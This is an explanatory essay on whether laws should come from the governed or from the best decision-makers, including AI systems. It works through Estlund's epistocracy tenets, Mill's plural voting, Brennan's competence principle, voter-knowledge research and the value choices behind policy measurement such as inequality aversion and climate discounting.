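# Should the governed make their own laws, or whoever decides best? Democratic authorship, epistocracy and rule by AI

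## What the dispute is about and the terms it uses

Governments make rules that people must follow whether or not they agree with them, and political philosophers have long disagreed about what could give anyone the right to do this. On one view, the right comes from the people themselves, and a law binds them because they made it, directly or through representatives they chose. On a rival view, the right comes from the quality of the decisions, and political power should go to whoever decides best. David Estlund coined the word "epistocracy", from the Greek for knowledge and rule, and uses it in *Democratic Authority* (2008) to mean government by those who know best.

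Both views are old. Plato thought that democracy drives expertise out of government, because politicians win office by appealing to people who cannot think well about hard questions. His remedy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy*, was rule by philosopher-kings. Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued in *The Social Contract* (1762) that citizens of a state that backs its laws with force can be free only if they make those laws themselves.

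Aristotle replied to Plato that no philosopher-kings exist. Even Jason Brennan accepts that reply in *Return of the Philosopher King*, a defence of epistocracy on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians. AI systems reopen the question because a machine might be able to fill the role when no available human can. An essay in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, already argues for handing a range of consequential decisions to AI systems, mainly on the ground that they will decide much better than people.

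Suppose a legislature has to set next year's income tax brackets and the rate for each. After months of bargaining, a majority has agreed on a schedule. The finance ministry also runs an AI system, which for ten years has forecast revenue, employment and poverty more accurately than the ministry's economists or any party's advisers. The system proposes a different schedule and forecasts that it would raise the same revenue with less poverty and fewer lost jobs. The legislators have no comparable evidence for their schedule, but they were elected by the people who will pay the tax.

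Researchers have tested AI tax-setting in simulations. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the AI Economist, a program by Zheng and colleagues in which simulated workers learn to do as well as they can for themselves after tax, while a planner learns the tax schedule that scores highest on a measure of social welfare. In *LLM Economist* (2025), a large language model plays the planner. Its schedule scored 93% above the statutory US schedule on the chosen welfare measure. A schedule the researchers found by searching with a standard formula from tax economics scored 114% above the US schedule. Both gains were in simulated populations, on a measure the researchers chose, and the survey notes that the ranking of schedules depends on the measure. For now, though, we can assume that the ministry's system is right and its schedule is better.

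### Being right, being obeyed and having the right to rule

Philosophers call a source that gives people reasons to believe something a theoretical authority. A forecaster with a good record is one, but the usual example is a doctor, whose diagnosis is a reason to think that you have the illness. A practical authority, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) explains, issues directives that are reasons to act. Expertise alone does not give a doctor practical authority. Estlund observes that a doctor is allowed to operate on you mainly because you agreed to it. Most people never agreed to their government, so its authority needs some other justification, and people have long been tempted to use expertise.

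Whether people obey is a separate, factual question. If the tax office started collecting under the AI system's schedule and nearly everyone paid, many because they believed the system was entitled to set the rates, the system would have what philosophers call de facto authority. The sociologist Max Weber used the word "legitimacy" for something close to this, the belief of subjects that their rulers have the right to rule. According to Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, writers on automated decision systems often follow Weber's usage without saying so, or confuse legitimacy with accuracy, expertise or efficiency. Stone and Mittelstadt object to relying on public belief because the public can be mistaken. Volkswagen and Enron had good reputations until their misconduct came out. People also grow reluctant to re-examine an institution once they deal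 with it every day, and an automated tax system would benefit from that reluctance.

Authority, in this dispute, is the power to impose duties on others by directing them, so that they must comply because someone with that power told them to. A legislature uses this power when it sets a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. Driving at 60 on a clear road may have been permissible the day before, but now it is not, because the legislature chose that number. Had it chosen 50, drivers would have had a duty to keep to 50. Robert Paul Wolff, an anarchist philosopher who denied that any state has this power, described obedience as doing what someone tells you to do "because he tells you to do it". The tax office will take your money whatever your motive, but authority concerns what you owe. If the legislature has authority, you owe what its tax schedule demands even though a better schedule was available.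 An AI system's schedule, however good, doesn't make you owe anything by being issued if the system has no authority.

States also fine people, seize their wages and imprison some of them. Using or threatening force in this way is coercion, and it needs its own justification. Legitimacy is the moral permissibility of making and enforcing political decisions. Estlund adds that the permission must come from the process that produced the decision, but someone who cares only about results would reject that condition, so it is better left out of the definition. Estlund illustrates the difference between authority and legitimacy with a tax. If the state's demand gives you no moral duty to pay, the state lacks authority. If it would be wrong for the state to jail you for not paying, the state acts illegitimately by doing so. Either failure can occur without the other. Some philosophers hold, for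 example, that a state may permissibly enforce rules on people who have no duty to obey them.

Objections to expert rule divide along the same line. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) discusses who should choose the values that AI systems follow. One objection to leaving the choice to experts is that it gives some people illegitimate authority over others, and another is that it subjects people to illegitimate coercion. The paper finds the coercion objection more promising, but that objection depends on showing that an AI system's values can coerce its users at all. Coercion is easier to show with a binding tax schedule, because officials will collect the money by force if they have to.

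Legitimacy also differs from justice, though writers often blur the two. A government may be entitled to pass a law that turns out to be unjust. Philosophers disagree about whether just institutions can be illegitimate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), John Rawls held that just institutions are always legitimate, whereas Philip Pettit allows that a state can be illegitimate if it imposes a just social order in the wrong way. A faultless tax schedule that nobody authorised would be an example of Pettit's case.

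### Results, procedures and mixtures of the two

Instrumentalism is the view that a form of government can be justified only by its results. Richard Arneson argues that because political power is power over other people, only protecting those people's interests or rights could justify holding it, so the quality of outcomes must determine who gets it. Instrumentalists need not favour experts. John Stuart Mill argued that democracy forces rulers to attend to more people's interests than aristocracy does, though he also wanted extra votes for the educated. But a pure instrumentalist who accepts the AI system's forecast, including side effects, has no objection in principle to letting the system set the tax.

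Proceduralism is the view that the way people make a decision can justify it apart from its results. Some proceduralists appeal to equality. They argue that when people who must share a society disagree about how to run it, they treat one another as equals by giving everyone an equal say. Others appeal to self-government. In *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy*, Lovett and Zuehl imagine a competent and benevolent dictator who prevents famine, keeps the peace and respects everyone's rights. They think the dictator's subjects would still be missing something. Destri (2020), in *Extrinsic Democratic Proceduralism*, correctly presents instrumentalism and proceduralism as the two main ways to defend democratic legitimacy. But instrumentalism could equally support a case against democracy if another system produced better results.

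Mixed views give weight to both fair procedure and good results. Few philosophers deny that results matter, and Estlund argues against relying on fairness alone. Flipping a coin between two tax schedules is fair, since no citizen has more influence than any other, and it is far cheaper than an election. If democracy were valuable only because it is fair, the coin would do just as well, which hardly anyone would accept. People must therefore expect voters to show some intelligence. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), Estlund compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer must carry out a proper verdict even when the jury was wrong, but would have no such duty if trials had no tendency to find the truth. Estlund thinks democratic laws bind in a similar way, because they come from a procedure that beats chance and does best among those that every reasonable point of view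 could accept. A more accurate procedure could therefore lack authority if some reasonable points of view could not accept it.

### Epistocracy, AI rule and lesser uses of AI

Epistocracy is rule by those who know best or decide most reliably. It does not require a single ruler or a small caste. Brennan calls a regime epistocratic to the extent that it formally distributes political power according to competence and the good faith to use it. Under one possible design, only citizens who pass a competence test could vote. Under another, everyone could vote, but a knowledge quiz would determine how much each vote counted. A third would keep an ordinary legislature and give a council of the competent a veto over its laws.

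AI rule is an arrangement in which an AI system's decisions are binding law or policy, whether or not the system decides well. Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, uses the narrower term "AI epistocracy" for rule by an AI that is more likely to make correct decisions than any humans, alone or together. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) defines "algocracy", another term in the literature, as rule by algorithms.

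Most uses of AI in government fall well short of rule. The tax schedule shows four degrees of involvement.

| Degree | What the AI system does | What makes the schedule binding | How people can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises | Forecasts the effects of schedules that legislators propose | A vote of the legislature | Legislators ignore the advice |
| Drafts | Writes a schedule | A vote of the legislature | Legislators amend or reject the draft |
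| Decides under revocable delegation | Sets rates that take effect without a vote | An earlier statute handing over the task | The legislature overrides the rates or repeals the statute |
| Rules | Sets rates that no human body may override | The constitution, or whatever else keeps the system in place | No lawful way exists |

In law, the important distinction is between AI that drafts laws and AI that has been delegated the power to make them. When an AI only drafts, humans must vote on its output before it can change anyone's taxes. Under delegation, the output binds people without that vote, so even revocable delegation is a limited form of AI rule. Irrevocable delegation can be called "full AI rule". Lovett and Zuehl describe its limiting case, a legislative algorithm that takes in current social conditions and always produces perfectly just laws.

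*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) makes the same distinction. It argues that judgements a public forms with AI's help can help citizens understand what they think, but that making those judgements binding would be "profoundly disempowering". This is partly because people normally authorise their rulers on conditions, and nobody would seem qualified to resist a judgement that everyone deemed superintelligent. The worry also applies short of full AI rule, because a legislature that may repeal a delegation but never feels competent to do so has kept little control.

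Practice can also differ from the legal form at the lower degrees. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of COMPAS, software that scores the risk posed by defendants awaiting trial. Judges still decide whether to detain defendants, but Stone and Mittelstadt think the scores in effect moved some of the state's power to Northpointe, the company behind the software. Similarly, a legislature that passed every AI draft unread would fit the table's second row in law but not in practice.

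### The epistocratic argument in three tenets

The case for giving power to those who know best has a simple structure. Estlund breaks it into three tenets:

1. **The truth tenet.** There are correct answers to political questions. More exactly, there are true standards for judging political decisions that do not depend on how anyone made the decision.
2. **The knowledge tenet.** Some people, relatively few, know those standards better than others do.
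3. **The authority tenet.** Their better knowledge is a warrant for their having political authority over the rest.

The sections that follow test these in turn, beginning with the positive case for rule by better decision-makers.

The truth tenet requires very little metaphysics. Estlund uses "true" in a minimal sense: if a tax that falls hardest on the poorest is unjust, then it is true that it is unjust. An independent standard is one by which a decision can be wrong however fairly people reached it. Anyone who denies that such standards exist must say that campaigners for civil rights laws were confused when they thought they were demanding something just, because nothing outside the political process could make one outcome better than another.

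The knowledge tenet is modest too. It requires only that some people judge better than others, not that they are infallible or that everyone agrees on who they are. It is compatible with equal respect for everyone, which doesn't imply that upbringing and education leave everyone equally wise. The argument does assume that those who know more will act on their knowledge in at least ordinary good faith. For an AI system, the matching assumption would be that it pursues the ends people gave it.

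Estlund's knowledge tenet concerns knowledge of what ought to be done, so extending it to machines takes some care. Ten years of accurate forecasts show that the ministry's system can predict how a tax schedule will affect employment and poverty, but not that it can judge better than the legislators whether a fall in poverty is worth a given loss of jobs.

The remaining step is from knowledge to power. Viehoff, in *Authority and Expertise*, calls this step, the authority tenet, "the epistocratic claim" and remarks that most people think it false, though it is hard to say why. Estlund grants the first two tenets but rejects this one, because people can reasonably doubt that the supposed experts are experts. Brennan also rejects it but still defends epistocracy, using an "anti-authority tenet" instead. It says that when citizens are ignorant, incompetent or morally unreasonable about politics,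 that justifies reducing or removing their power over others, in order to protect the innocent. This premise is easier to defend but justifies less. Applied to the tax schedule, it could at most disqualify the legislature or the voters who chose it, and would not by itself give the AI system the right to set any of the rates.

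## The argument that better decision-makers should rule

### Governing as a skill

The oldest argument for expert rule compares governing to a craft. Plato's *Republic* describes a ship whose master is bigger and stronger than anyone else aboard, but slightly deaf, with poor eyesight and little knowledge of navigation. The master stands for the people of a democracy, and the sailors stand for its politicians. The sailors fight over the helm although none of them has studied how to steer, and they insist that nobody can teach it. They beg the master for control, drug him if they have to, and call anyone who is good at helping them get it a fine navigator. They dismiss the true pilot, who studies the seasons, the winds and the stars, as a useless stargazer.

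The ship illustrates Plato's complaint that democracy rewards skill at winning power rather than at using it. He adds that sick people, rich or poor, go to the doctor's door, so people who need governing should go to whoever knows how to govern. The comparison is most convincing when everyone wants the same thing from the expert, as patients want to recover. A pilot's knowledge of the stars can't settle a disagreement among the passengers about where the ship should go.

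In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill proposed a vote for nearly everyone and several votes for the educated. He imagined two people with a joint interest in some business who disagree about it. One has to give way, and Mill thought it should be the one with worse judgement. In a national vote nobody has to give way completely, because everyone's opinion can be counted, with some counting for more. Mill rejected wealth as the test of who should get extra votes, because it depends too much on luck. Until there were trustworthy national examinations, he would have used occupation as a rough guide, giving two or more votes to foremen, bankers and manufacturers who had done the job for perhaps three years. Anyone, however poor, could earn the same privilege by passing a voluntary exam. But Mill held that the educated must never have enough votes to outweigh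 everybody else, or they would pass laws for the benefit of their own class.

Mill called it a "personal injustice" to deny people a vote on matters that concern them, though he would have excluded anyone who could not read, write and do simple arithmetic, anyone who paid no taxes and anyone on poor relief. Turner (2024), in *What justifies electoral voice?*, points out that this is in tension with matching votes to competence, which would leave a hopelessly incompetent voter with none. Turner's solution is that voting both informs the government of a person's interests, which takes no special competence, and helps steer policy towards the common good, which does. Miller (2015), in *The Place of Plural Voting in Mill's Conception of Representative Government*, argues against many interpreters' reading of plural voting as a stopgap until the working class had better schooling. Turner notes,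 however, that Mill later conceded in his *Autobiography* that good education for all might make extra votes unnecessary.

### Power as a means to good results

Mill thought that the wiser person has a claim to more influence, but Richard Arneson denies that anyone has such a claim. In *Democracy is not intrinsically just*, Arneson (2004) borrows a principle from Bertolt Brecht's play *The Caucasian Chalk Circle*, in which a character declares that things belong to the people who are good for them. Applied to politics, this means that you have a right to political power only to the extent that your having it produces the best results overall. On this view, no one is born with a right to political power, whether it is an aristocrat's right to rule or an ordinary citizen's right to an equal vote.

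Arneson (2019), in *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes*, uses a rescue to show how a duty to obey could arise without any such right. A boat full of refugees sinks off a beach. The sunbathers ought to help if they can do so without unreasonable sacrifice. A few of them have lifeguard training and could organise a rescue that saves everyone, but only if the others follow their orders. Arneson concludes that the others must obey, because they already owe help to the people in the water and obeying is the only way to give it. (Joseph Raz built a general theory of authority on a related idea.) People also owe it to one another to support a government that keeps the vulnerable safe. So if only a nondemocratic government could do that in some country, which Arneson calls a "big if", its people would have a duty to cooperate with it.

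He also denies that the best experts would be entitled to rule. Expert government might produce better laws and still leave people worse off, because having the vote may make citizens more public-spirited and more willing to cooperate. Arneson supports democracy because he thinks it is likely to give the best results in a wide range of modern conditions. So even if the finance ministry's AI system produced a better tax schedule, an instrumentalist would still have to ask how the country would fare over the following decades if its citizens no longer argued about taxes.

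### From a bad jury to a bad electorate

Jason Brennan's argument in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011) starts with three juries in criminal trials. The first ignores the evidence and convicts the defendant. The second convicts on the basis of wishful thinking and bizarre conspiracy theories. The third convicts the defendant for being a Muslim. Each jury later admits what it did. Brennan thinks that the defendants would have no duty to accept these verdicts and that the state would act unjustly by enforcing them.

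He draws from this the competence principle, which holds that it is unjust to take people's lives, liberty or property by force, or to alter their prospects significantly, because of a decision by an incompetent or morally unreasonable body. It is equally unjust if a normally competent body makes that particular decision in an incompetent or unreasonable way. If a jury judges a hundred cases carefully and then decides one on a whim, its good record does not justify the last verdict to the defendant. The decision is unjust even if it happens to be correct. A doctor who prescribes whatever drug a witch doctor spells out in alphabet soup wrongs the patient, even if it turns out to be the right drug.

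Brennan then extends the principle from juries to officials, and from officials to voters. He argues that governments, like juries, impose their decisions by force, often when the stakes are high, so citizens are entitled to competent officials. Since voters choose those officials, citizens are entitled to competent voters too. If a majority picks a president at random, or out of racism, it exposes children, resident foreigners and the better-informed minority to a serious risk that they cannot escape. One vote almost never changes a result, but Brennan argues that it still gives an ignorant voter a small share of power. If it did not, taking away people's votes would not disempower them.

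The analogy has limits. Brennan's jurors admit how they reached their verdict, but voters seldom do, and survey evidence of widespread ignorance does not show that ignorance decided a particular election. The remedies also differ. A court that discovers a jury behaved badly can throw out the verdict and order a new trial, but it does not bar everyone who fails a test from jury service. Brennan acknowledges that, as another remedy, a constitution could put more questions beyond the reach of majorities. He claims only that restricted voting would be less unjust than universal suffrage, and he compares the injustice of a voter exam to that of a minimum voting age.

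### What voters know and whether it matters

The argument needs evidence that many voters are incompetent. Ilya Somin argues in *Democracy and Political Ignorance* (2013) that they might be, because one vote is so unlikely to decide a national election that learning about politics is a poor use of most people's time. In a 2000 US survey that he analysed, the average respondent got fewer than half of about thirty factual questions right.

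The economist Bryan Caplan argues that voters' mistakes lean the same way. If they were random, mistakes in opposite directions could cancel out, and ignorance might do little harm. In *What Makes People Think like Economists?*, Caplan (2001) used a 1996 telephone survey in which 1,510 members of the American public and 250 economists with doctorates answered the same questions. For many questions, respondents said whether something was a major reason (scored 2), a minor reason (1) or no reason at all (0) why the economy was not doing better.

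| Possible reason | Public's average | Economists' average |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign aid spending is too high | 1.52 | 0.15 |
| Companies are sending jobs overseas | 1.59 | 0.47 |
| Technology is displacing workers | 1.26 | 0.29 |
| Taxes are too high | 1.50 | 0.78 |
| Education and job training are inadequate | 1.57 | 1.63 |

In *Systematically Biased Beliefs*, a chapter of *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, Caplan attributes such gaps to several biases, such as underestimating the benefits of dealing with foreigners and of saving labour, and thinking the economy is in worse shape than it is. The gap has persisted. Sapienza and Zingales later compared the answers of a panel of senior economists and the public to 19 questions and found an average difference of 35 percentage points, according to Chicago Booth's *Economists versus everyone else*. About three-quarters of the public thought a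 "Buy American" policy was good for manufacturing employment, against 11% of the economists.

These surveys measure disagreement with economists, which is error only if the economists are right. Caplan's *Systematically Biased Beliefs About Economics* (2002) found that neither economists' self-interest nor their political leanings explained the gap. But impartial economists can still miss something. The public of 1996 may have exaggerated the harm from trade, though some of that harm was real. Autor, Dorn and Hanson estimated in *The China Syndrome* (2013) that competition from Chinese imports explained about a quarter of the fall in US manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007.

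Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels make a different charge in *Democracy for Realists* (2016), that voters punish incumbents for events no government controls. Sharks killed four people on the New Jersey coast in the summer of 1916, and Achen and Bartels estimate that the attacks reduced President Woodrow Wilson's vote share in the state's beach counties by about three percentage points that November. This famous example is weak evidence, because Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall (2018) examined every fatal shark attack in US history and found little sign that such attacks hurt the president's party.

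Defenders of ordinary voters reply that people can choose well without knowing much. A voter who has never read a candidate's tax plan can guess much of it from the candidate's party. Arthur Lupia (1994) studied how Californians voted on five complicated ballot measures about car insurance. Voters who knew little about the measures but knew which ones the insurance industry supported voted much like well-informed voters. Richard Lau and David Redlawsk (1997) estimated that about 75% of voters in five US presidential elections made the choice they would have made with full information.

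Shortcuts can also mislead. Bartels reported in 2002 that more than half of strong Democrats in a 1988 survey said inflation had got worse under President Reagan, although it had fallen from 13.5% to about 4%. In *Uninformed Votes* (1996), he compared informed and uninformed voters with similar social characteristics across six presidential elections. The two groups would have voted alike if shortcuts worked perfectly, but an individual's chance of supporting a given candidate differed by about ten percentage points, on average, from what full information would predict. Much of this difference cancelled out across the electorate, but incumbents still did almost five points better than they would have if voters had been fully informed. That is enough to change a close election, but these voters were still far from deciding like the jury that ignored the trial.

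### Institutions that would give knowledge more power

In 2011 Brennan proposed a voter exam, similar to a driving test, on basic social science and the candidates. He admits that it could fail competent people, such as a woman who knows nothing about the candidates but follows the advice of her well-informed sister. The party in power might also write the exam to exclude its opponents. Mill had a similar worry, so he limited his compulsory test to copying out a sentence and doing a sum. He expected that testing voters on history or geography would lead to favouritism and fraud. Brennan suggests trying the exam in one US state first, preferably a relatively uncorrupt one such as New Hampshire.

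Plural voting would exclude fewer people. An expert council with a veto could block bad laws but not write new ones, so it could not replace a bad law already in force.

Other designs give experts authority over whole subjects. Jeffrey, in *Limited Epistocracy and Political Inclusion*, defends rule by expert institutions within their own fields. Such an institution must have the best available knowledge of a subject that is not primarily political, and outsiders must be unable to work out that knowledge for themselves. The institution must be entitled to be believed on that subject, and its directives must bind people without an elected official's approval. Jeffrey imagines merging the US National Weather Service with the federal disaster agency, so that the agency's powers would take effect automatically when forecasters found that there was an emergency. An ordinary regulator would not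 count, because its powers come from a legislature. Jeffrey would allow these institutions to issue only directives that leave people several options, so that citizens stay involved.

In later work, Brennan has proposed enlightened preference voting, in which everyone still votes but officials count the votes differently. Voters mark a ballot, take a short quiz on political facts and record characteristics such as age and income. Statisticians then estimate how the same population would have voted if everyone had passed the quiz. The political scientist Scott Althaus developed this kind of estimate to study public opinion, and Brennan would make the result binding.

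Suppose a town of 1,000 voters holds a referendum on a property tax to pay for buses.

| Group | Quiz result | Voters | Votes for the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renters | Passed | 100 | 80 |
| Renters | Failed | 500 | 200 |
| Owners | Passed | 300 | 90 |
| Owners | Failed | 100 | 20 |

On an ordinary count the tax gets 390 votes, or 39%, and fails. If only those who passed the exam could vote, it would get 170 out of 400, or 42.5%, and still fail. If they had two votes each and everyone else had one, it would get 40%. Under enlightened preference voting, the tax passes with 60%. Among informed renters 80% favour it, so the estimate counts 80% of all 600 renters, or 480 votes, in favour. Among informed owners 30% favour it, which adds 120 of the 400 owners' votes. The results differ because more owners than renters passed the exam, which gives owners extra weight under the first two schemes.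 The estimate weights each group by its share of all voters.

The calculation assumes that informed renters differ from other renters only in what they know. If they also live closer to the planned bus routes, the estimate treats the effect of convenience as an effect of knowledge. Statisticians can adjust for where people live, but only if they think to ask about it. The people who choose the quiz questions and which characteristics to adjust for can therefore affect who wins.

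An AI system could serve as a veto council or an expert agency. Under Jeffrey's conditions, it could more easily qualify to declare weather emergencies than to set income tax rates, because tax is a primarily political subject. Voter exams and plural votes only rank human voters. An AI system might write or grade the exam, which would give it some influence, but people would still cast every vote. Mill's cap would in any case rule out a machine with enough votes to outweigh everyone else. Arneson argues that any test of political competence faces a difficulty, because a person can be knowledgeable and good at planning while pursuing bad ends, and nobody knows how to build a neutral test for good ones. An AI system could likewise pass a test of competence and still pursue bad ends.

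Enlightened preference voting is a mixed case, because people supply the votes and quiz answers but a statistical model determines the outcome. An AI system could run that model with far more detailed information about each voter. In the bus referendum, the model already adds 210 votes for the tax that nobody cast.

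## Whether policy performance can be measured apart from contested political ends

So far we have assumed that the finance ministry's AI system has the better tax schedule. The system forecasts less poverty and fewer lost jobs for the same revenue, but someone has to decide which results count, and how much, before calling its schedule better. Estlund's truth tenet, that political decisions can be right or wrong by an independent standard, could hold even if nobody can score a policy without first taking a side in politics. But in that case, a high score would be weak evidence that a decision-maker meets the independent standard.

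### From a policy's effects to a verdict

In February 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repealed the greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, estimating that this would leave American households and businesses better off by up to $1 trillion over 25 years. In August, *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, a study by the Washington environmental economics institute Resources for the Future, estimated that the repeal would cost society at least $700 billion through 2050, even without counting trucks. Both estimates came from benefit-cost analysis, in which analysts put a money value on each effect of a policy and add up the values.

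| Step | Facts it needs | Values it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing indicators | What the policy changes | Which changes matter |
| Weighting them | What people would give up for each | How much each ought to count |
| Comparing people | How much each person gains or loses | Whether gains to the worse off count for more |
| Discounting the future | How fast incomes will grow and what investments earn | Whether welfare counts for less because it comes later |
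| Deciding whose welfare counts | Whom the policy affects | Whether foreigners, future people or animals count, and equally |
| Estimating what would have happened otherwise | What the alternative would have produced | Almost none, beyond choosing what to find out |

Four of the six steps involve questions of both value and fact. The exceptions are deciding whose welfare counts, which is almost entirely a question of value, and estimating what would have happened otherwise, which is almost entirely a question of fact.

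The choice of indicators explains part of the gap between the two vehicle estimates. The EPA left climate damage out of its total, arguing that the repeal would change global temperature by less than the uncertainty in the estimates. Resources for the Future replies that small changes from many policies add up, and that analysts should include an uncertain effect and state how uncertain it is. The degree of uncertainty is a purely factual question, but leaving a cost out of the total in effect values it at zero. *EPA's Misleading Claim of $1.3 Trillion in Deregulatory 'Savings'* (McDonald, 2026) points out that the savings figure officials quoted includes none of the standards' benefits, and that by one of the EPA's own calculations the repeal could cost billions.

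The agency had reasoned in the same way a month before the repeal. According to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026), it stopped putting a dollar value on the deaths and illnesses that its rules on ozone and fine particles prevent, because it considered its past valuations too uncertain. The EPA told Good Morning America that it would still consider lives saved, but any comparison in dollars will leave them out.

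Analysts must decide how much weight to give fuel savings. In 2024 the EPA counted the fuel that a more efficient car saves over its whole life. In 2026 it counted only the first two and a half years, arguing that the standards push people into cars they like less and that this loss cancels out most of the saving. How much buyers dislike those cars is a factual question, and Resources for the Future thinks the EPA misread the research on it. But if buyers dislike efficient cars only because they underestimate what they will spend on fuel, an analyst has to choose between respecting what they want when they choose a car and counting the money they would save.

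Much of the harm from American emissions falls on people in other countries or people not yet born. An analyst who counts only living Americans will find less harm, and temperature measurements cannot show that this choice of whom to count is wrong.

Resources for the Future simulated car sales with and without the standards, keeping fuel prices and other laws the same. It assumed that carmakers would not go back to selling less efficient cars than they did in 2025. If they did, the repeal would cost more. Evidence could in principle settle whether they would, and an experiment often gives the best evidence. *Experimental Design for Policy Choice* (2026) reanalyses a trial of Progresa, a Mexican programme that paid poor families to keep their children in school. The researchers used the trial's first results to design a second round to find the best subsidy. They estimate that this would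 raise graduation rates about 1.5 percentage points above those under the best subsidy the original trial could identify. Their method directs the experiment towards policies that are likely to increase welfare, so someone has to define welfare before the experiment starts.

### Two policies and three people

Suppose three people have incomes of 10, 50 and 120 under policy A, and 25, 50 and 90 under policy B. The mean income is higher under policy A, at 60 compared with 55, but the poorest person has two and a half times as much under policy B.

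In 1970 the economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a measure that reflects both total income and how equally people share it. The equally distributed equivalent income is the income that, if everyone had it, would be exactly as good as the actual unequal incomes. It depends on a number, ε, for aversion to inequality. Each income is raised to the power 1 − ε, and the mean of the results is raised to the power 1/(1 − ε). This formula is undefined when ε is 1, so the geometric mean is used instead. With ε at 1, policy A's equivalent income is the cube root of 10 × 50 × 120, or about 39.1, and policy B's is the cube root of 112,500, or about 48.3.

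| Aversion to inequality (ε) | Policy A | Policy B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 | 55.0 | A |
| 0.5 | 49.9 | 51.6 | B |
| 1 | 39.1 | 48.3 | B |
| 2 | 23.4 | 42.2 | B |

The two policies tie when ε is about 0.38. At that level, an extra dollar for one person counts about 1.3 times as much as an extra dollar for someone with twice the income. When ε is 1, it counts twice as much. People who agree about all six incomes can therefore disagree about which policy performed better without either side making an arithmetic mistake.

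Whether the inequality-aversion parameter ε has a correct value depends partly on the reason for the aversion. One reason is that an extra dollar adds less to a rich person's well-being than to a poor person's. Psychologists can study that, though the economist Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that nobody can observe whether one person's satisfaction is greater than another's. Another reason, which no survey of well-being could confirm or refute, is that helping the worse off matters more even when the gain in well-being is the same.

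### What the future is worth

Economists usually count a future cost for less than the same cost today. *Debating Climate Economics* (2019) explains that at a discount rate of 3%, £103 a year from now is worth £100 today. The choice of rate hardly matters over a year, but it can decide the result over a century. Damage of $1 trillion in a hundred years is worth about $249 billion today at 1.4%, and about $7.6 billion at 5%.

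The 1.4% rate comes from the *Stern Review*, a report on climate change that the economist Nicholas Stern led for the British government in 2006. It called for deep and immediate cuts in emissions, whereas most earlier economic models had recommended modest cuts that grew over time. Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, traced the difference to discounting. He used a standard formula:

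discount rate = ρ + (α × g)

Here g is the growth rate of consumption per person. The number α expresses how much less an extra dollar counts as people get richer, so it serves the same purpose between generations as Atkinson's ε does between people alive today. The pure rate of time preference, ρ, reduces the weight of later people's welfare merely because it comes later. Stern set ρ at 0.1% and α at 1, and expected growth of 1.3%, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%.

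Nordhaus then ran his own model of climate and the economy three times. Each run produced an optimal carbon price, the tax that would balance the cost of cutting emissions against the damage they do.

| Run | Time preference (ρ) | α | Carbon price in 2005, per ton of carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus's usual assumptions | 3%, falling to about 1% over 300 years | 1 | $17.12 |
| Stern's time preference | 0.1% | 1 | $159 |
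| Stern's time preference with a different α | 0.1% | 2.25 | $19.55 |

Changing ρ alone made the price about nine times higher. In the third run, nearly all of that increase disappeared, although ρ stayed the same. Nordhaus chose 2.25 because, with ρ close to zero, it fits observed returns on investment and amounts of saving.

Growth and investment returns are facts, or at least forecasts, but ρ is an ethical question, and the two economists answered it differently. The *Stern Review* argued that the only good reason to discount later people's welfare is the chance that humanity will not exist by then. Nordhaus replied with an example. Suppose climate change would destroy 0.01% of world output every year from 2200 onwards. On the *Review*'s assumptions, it would be worth giving up 15% of one year's world consumption, about $7 trillion, to prevent this. Nordhaus called that absurd. He also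 noted that, by the *Review*'s projections, people in 2200 would be more than ten times richer than the people making the sacrifice, even after severe climate damage.

These are serious objections, but they appeal to moral intuitions, which data on saving can't replace. What people earn and save today mostly reflects how they trade off their own money over time, and it doesn't show what they owe to people who will live in 2200. Nordhaus himself listed several ethical views besides Stern's, such as leaving each generation at least as much capital as the last one had, and did not choose among them.

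Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, asked experts in both fields for the right long-term discount rate. The median philosopher answered 2.4% and the median economist 2.0%. All but one of the philosophers and 77% of the economists could accept 2%. The median philosopher discounted later welfare by 0.075% a year, against 0.5% for the median economist, but had a higher α (1.25 against 1), which raises the discount rate, so the two differences offset each other. With the median values, a climate model gave 2020 carbon prices of $219 and $227 per ton of carbon dioxide.

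That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to measure performance without first settling every ethical question. But only 11 philosophers gave a discount rate, and the carbon price depended on how the researchers combined the answers. When they ran the model separately for each expert and took the median result, the prices fell to $112 and $130. So even after people have been asked about their values, someone has to choose how to combine them, and here that choice changed the carbon price by almost as much as many disputes between governments do.

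### What measurement can settle

Estlund replies to the worry that political standards are hopelessly contested by pointing to results that are bad by almost anyone's standard. Jay (2009), in *Keeping Truth Safe From Democracy*, lists these "primary bads", as Estlund calls them: war, famine, economic or political collapse, epidemic and genocide. Jay criticises much of Estlund's defence of democracy but thinks this part succeeds. Once people share an aim such as avoiding famine, how to achieve it is a factual question, and some people may know the answer better than others.

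We can use the primary bads to rank governments whose performance differs enormously. A regime that lets millions starve has performed worse than one that feeds them, regardless of what either did about inequality. The primary bads help much less in choosing between two tax schedules when neither would cause a famine. Stern and Nordhaus both wanted to avoid climate catastrophe but disagreed about how much to spend now on protection against it. Avoiding one bad can also make another more likely, as when closing businesses slows an epidemic but pushes the economy towards collapse.

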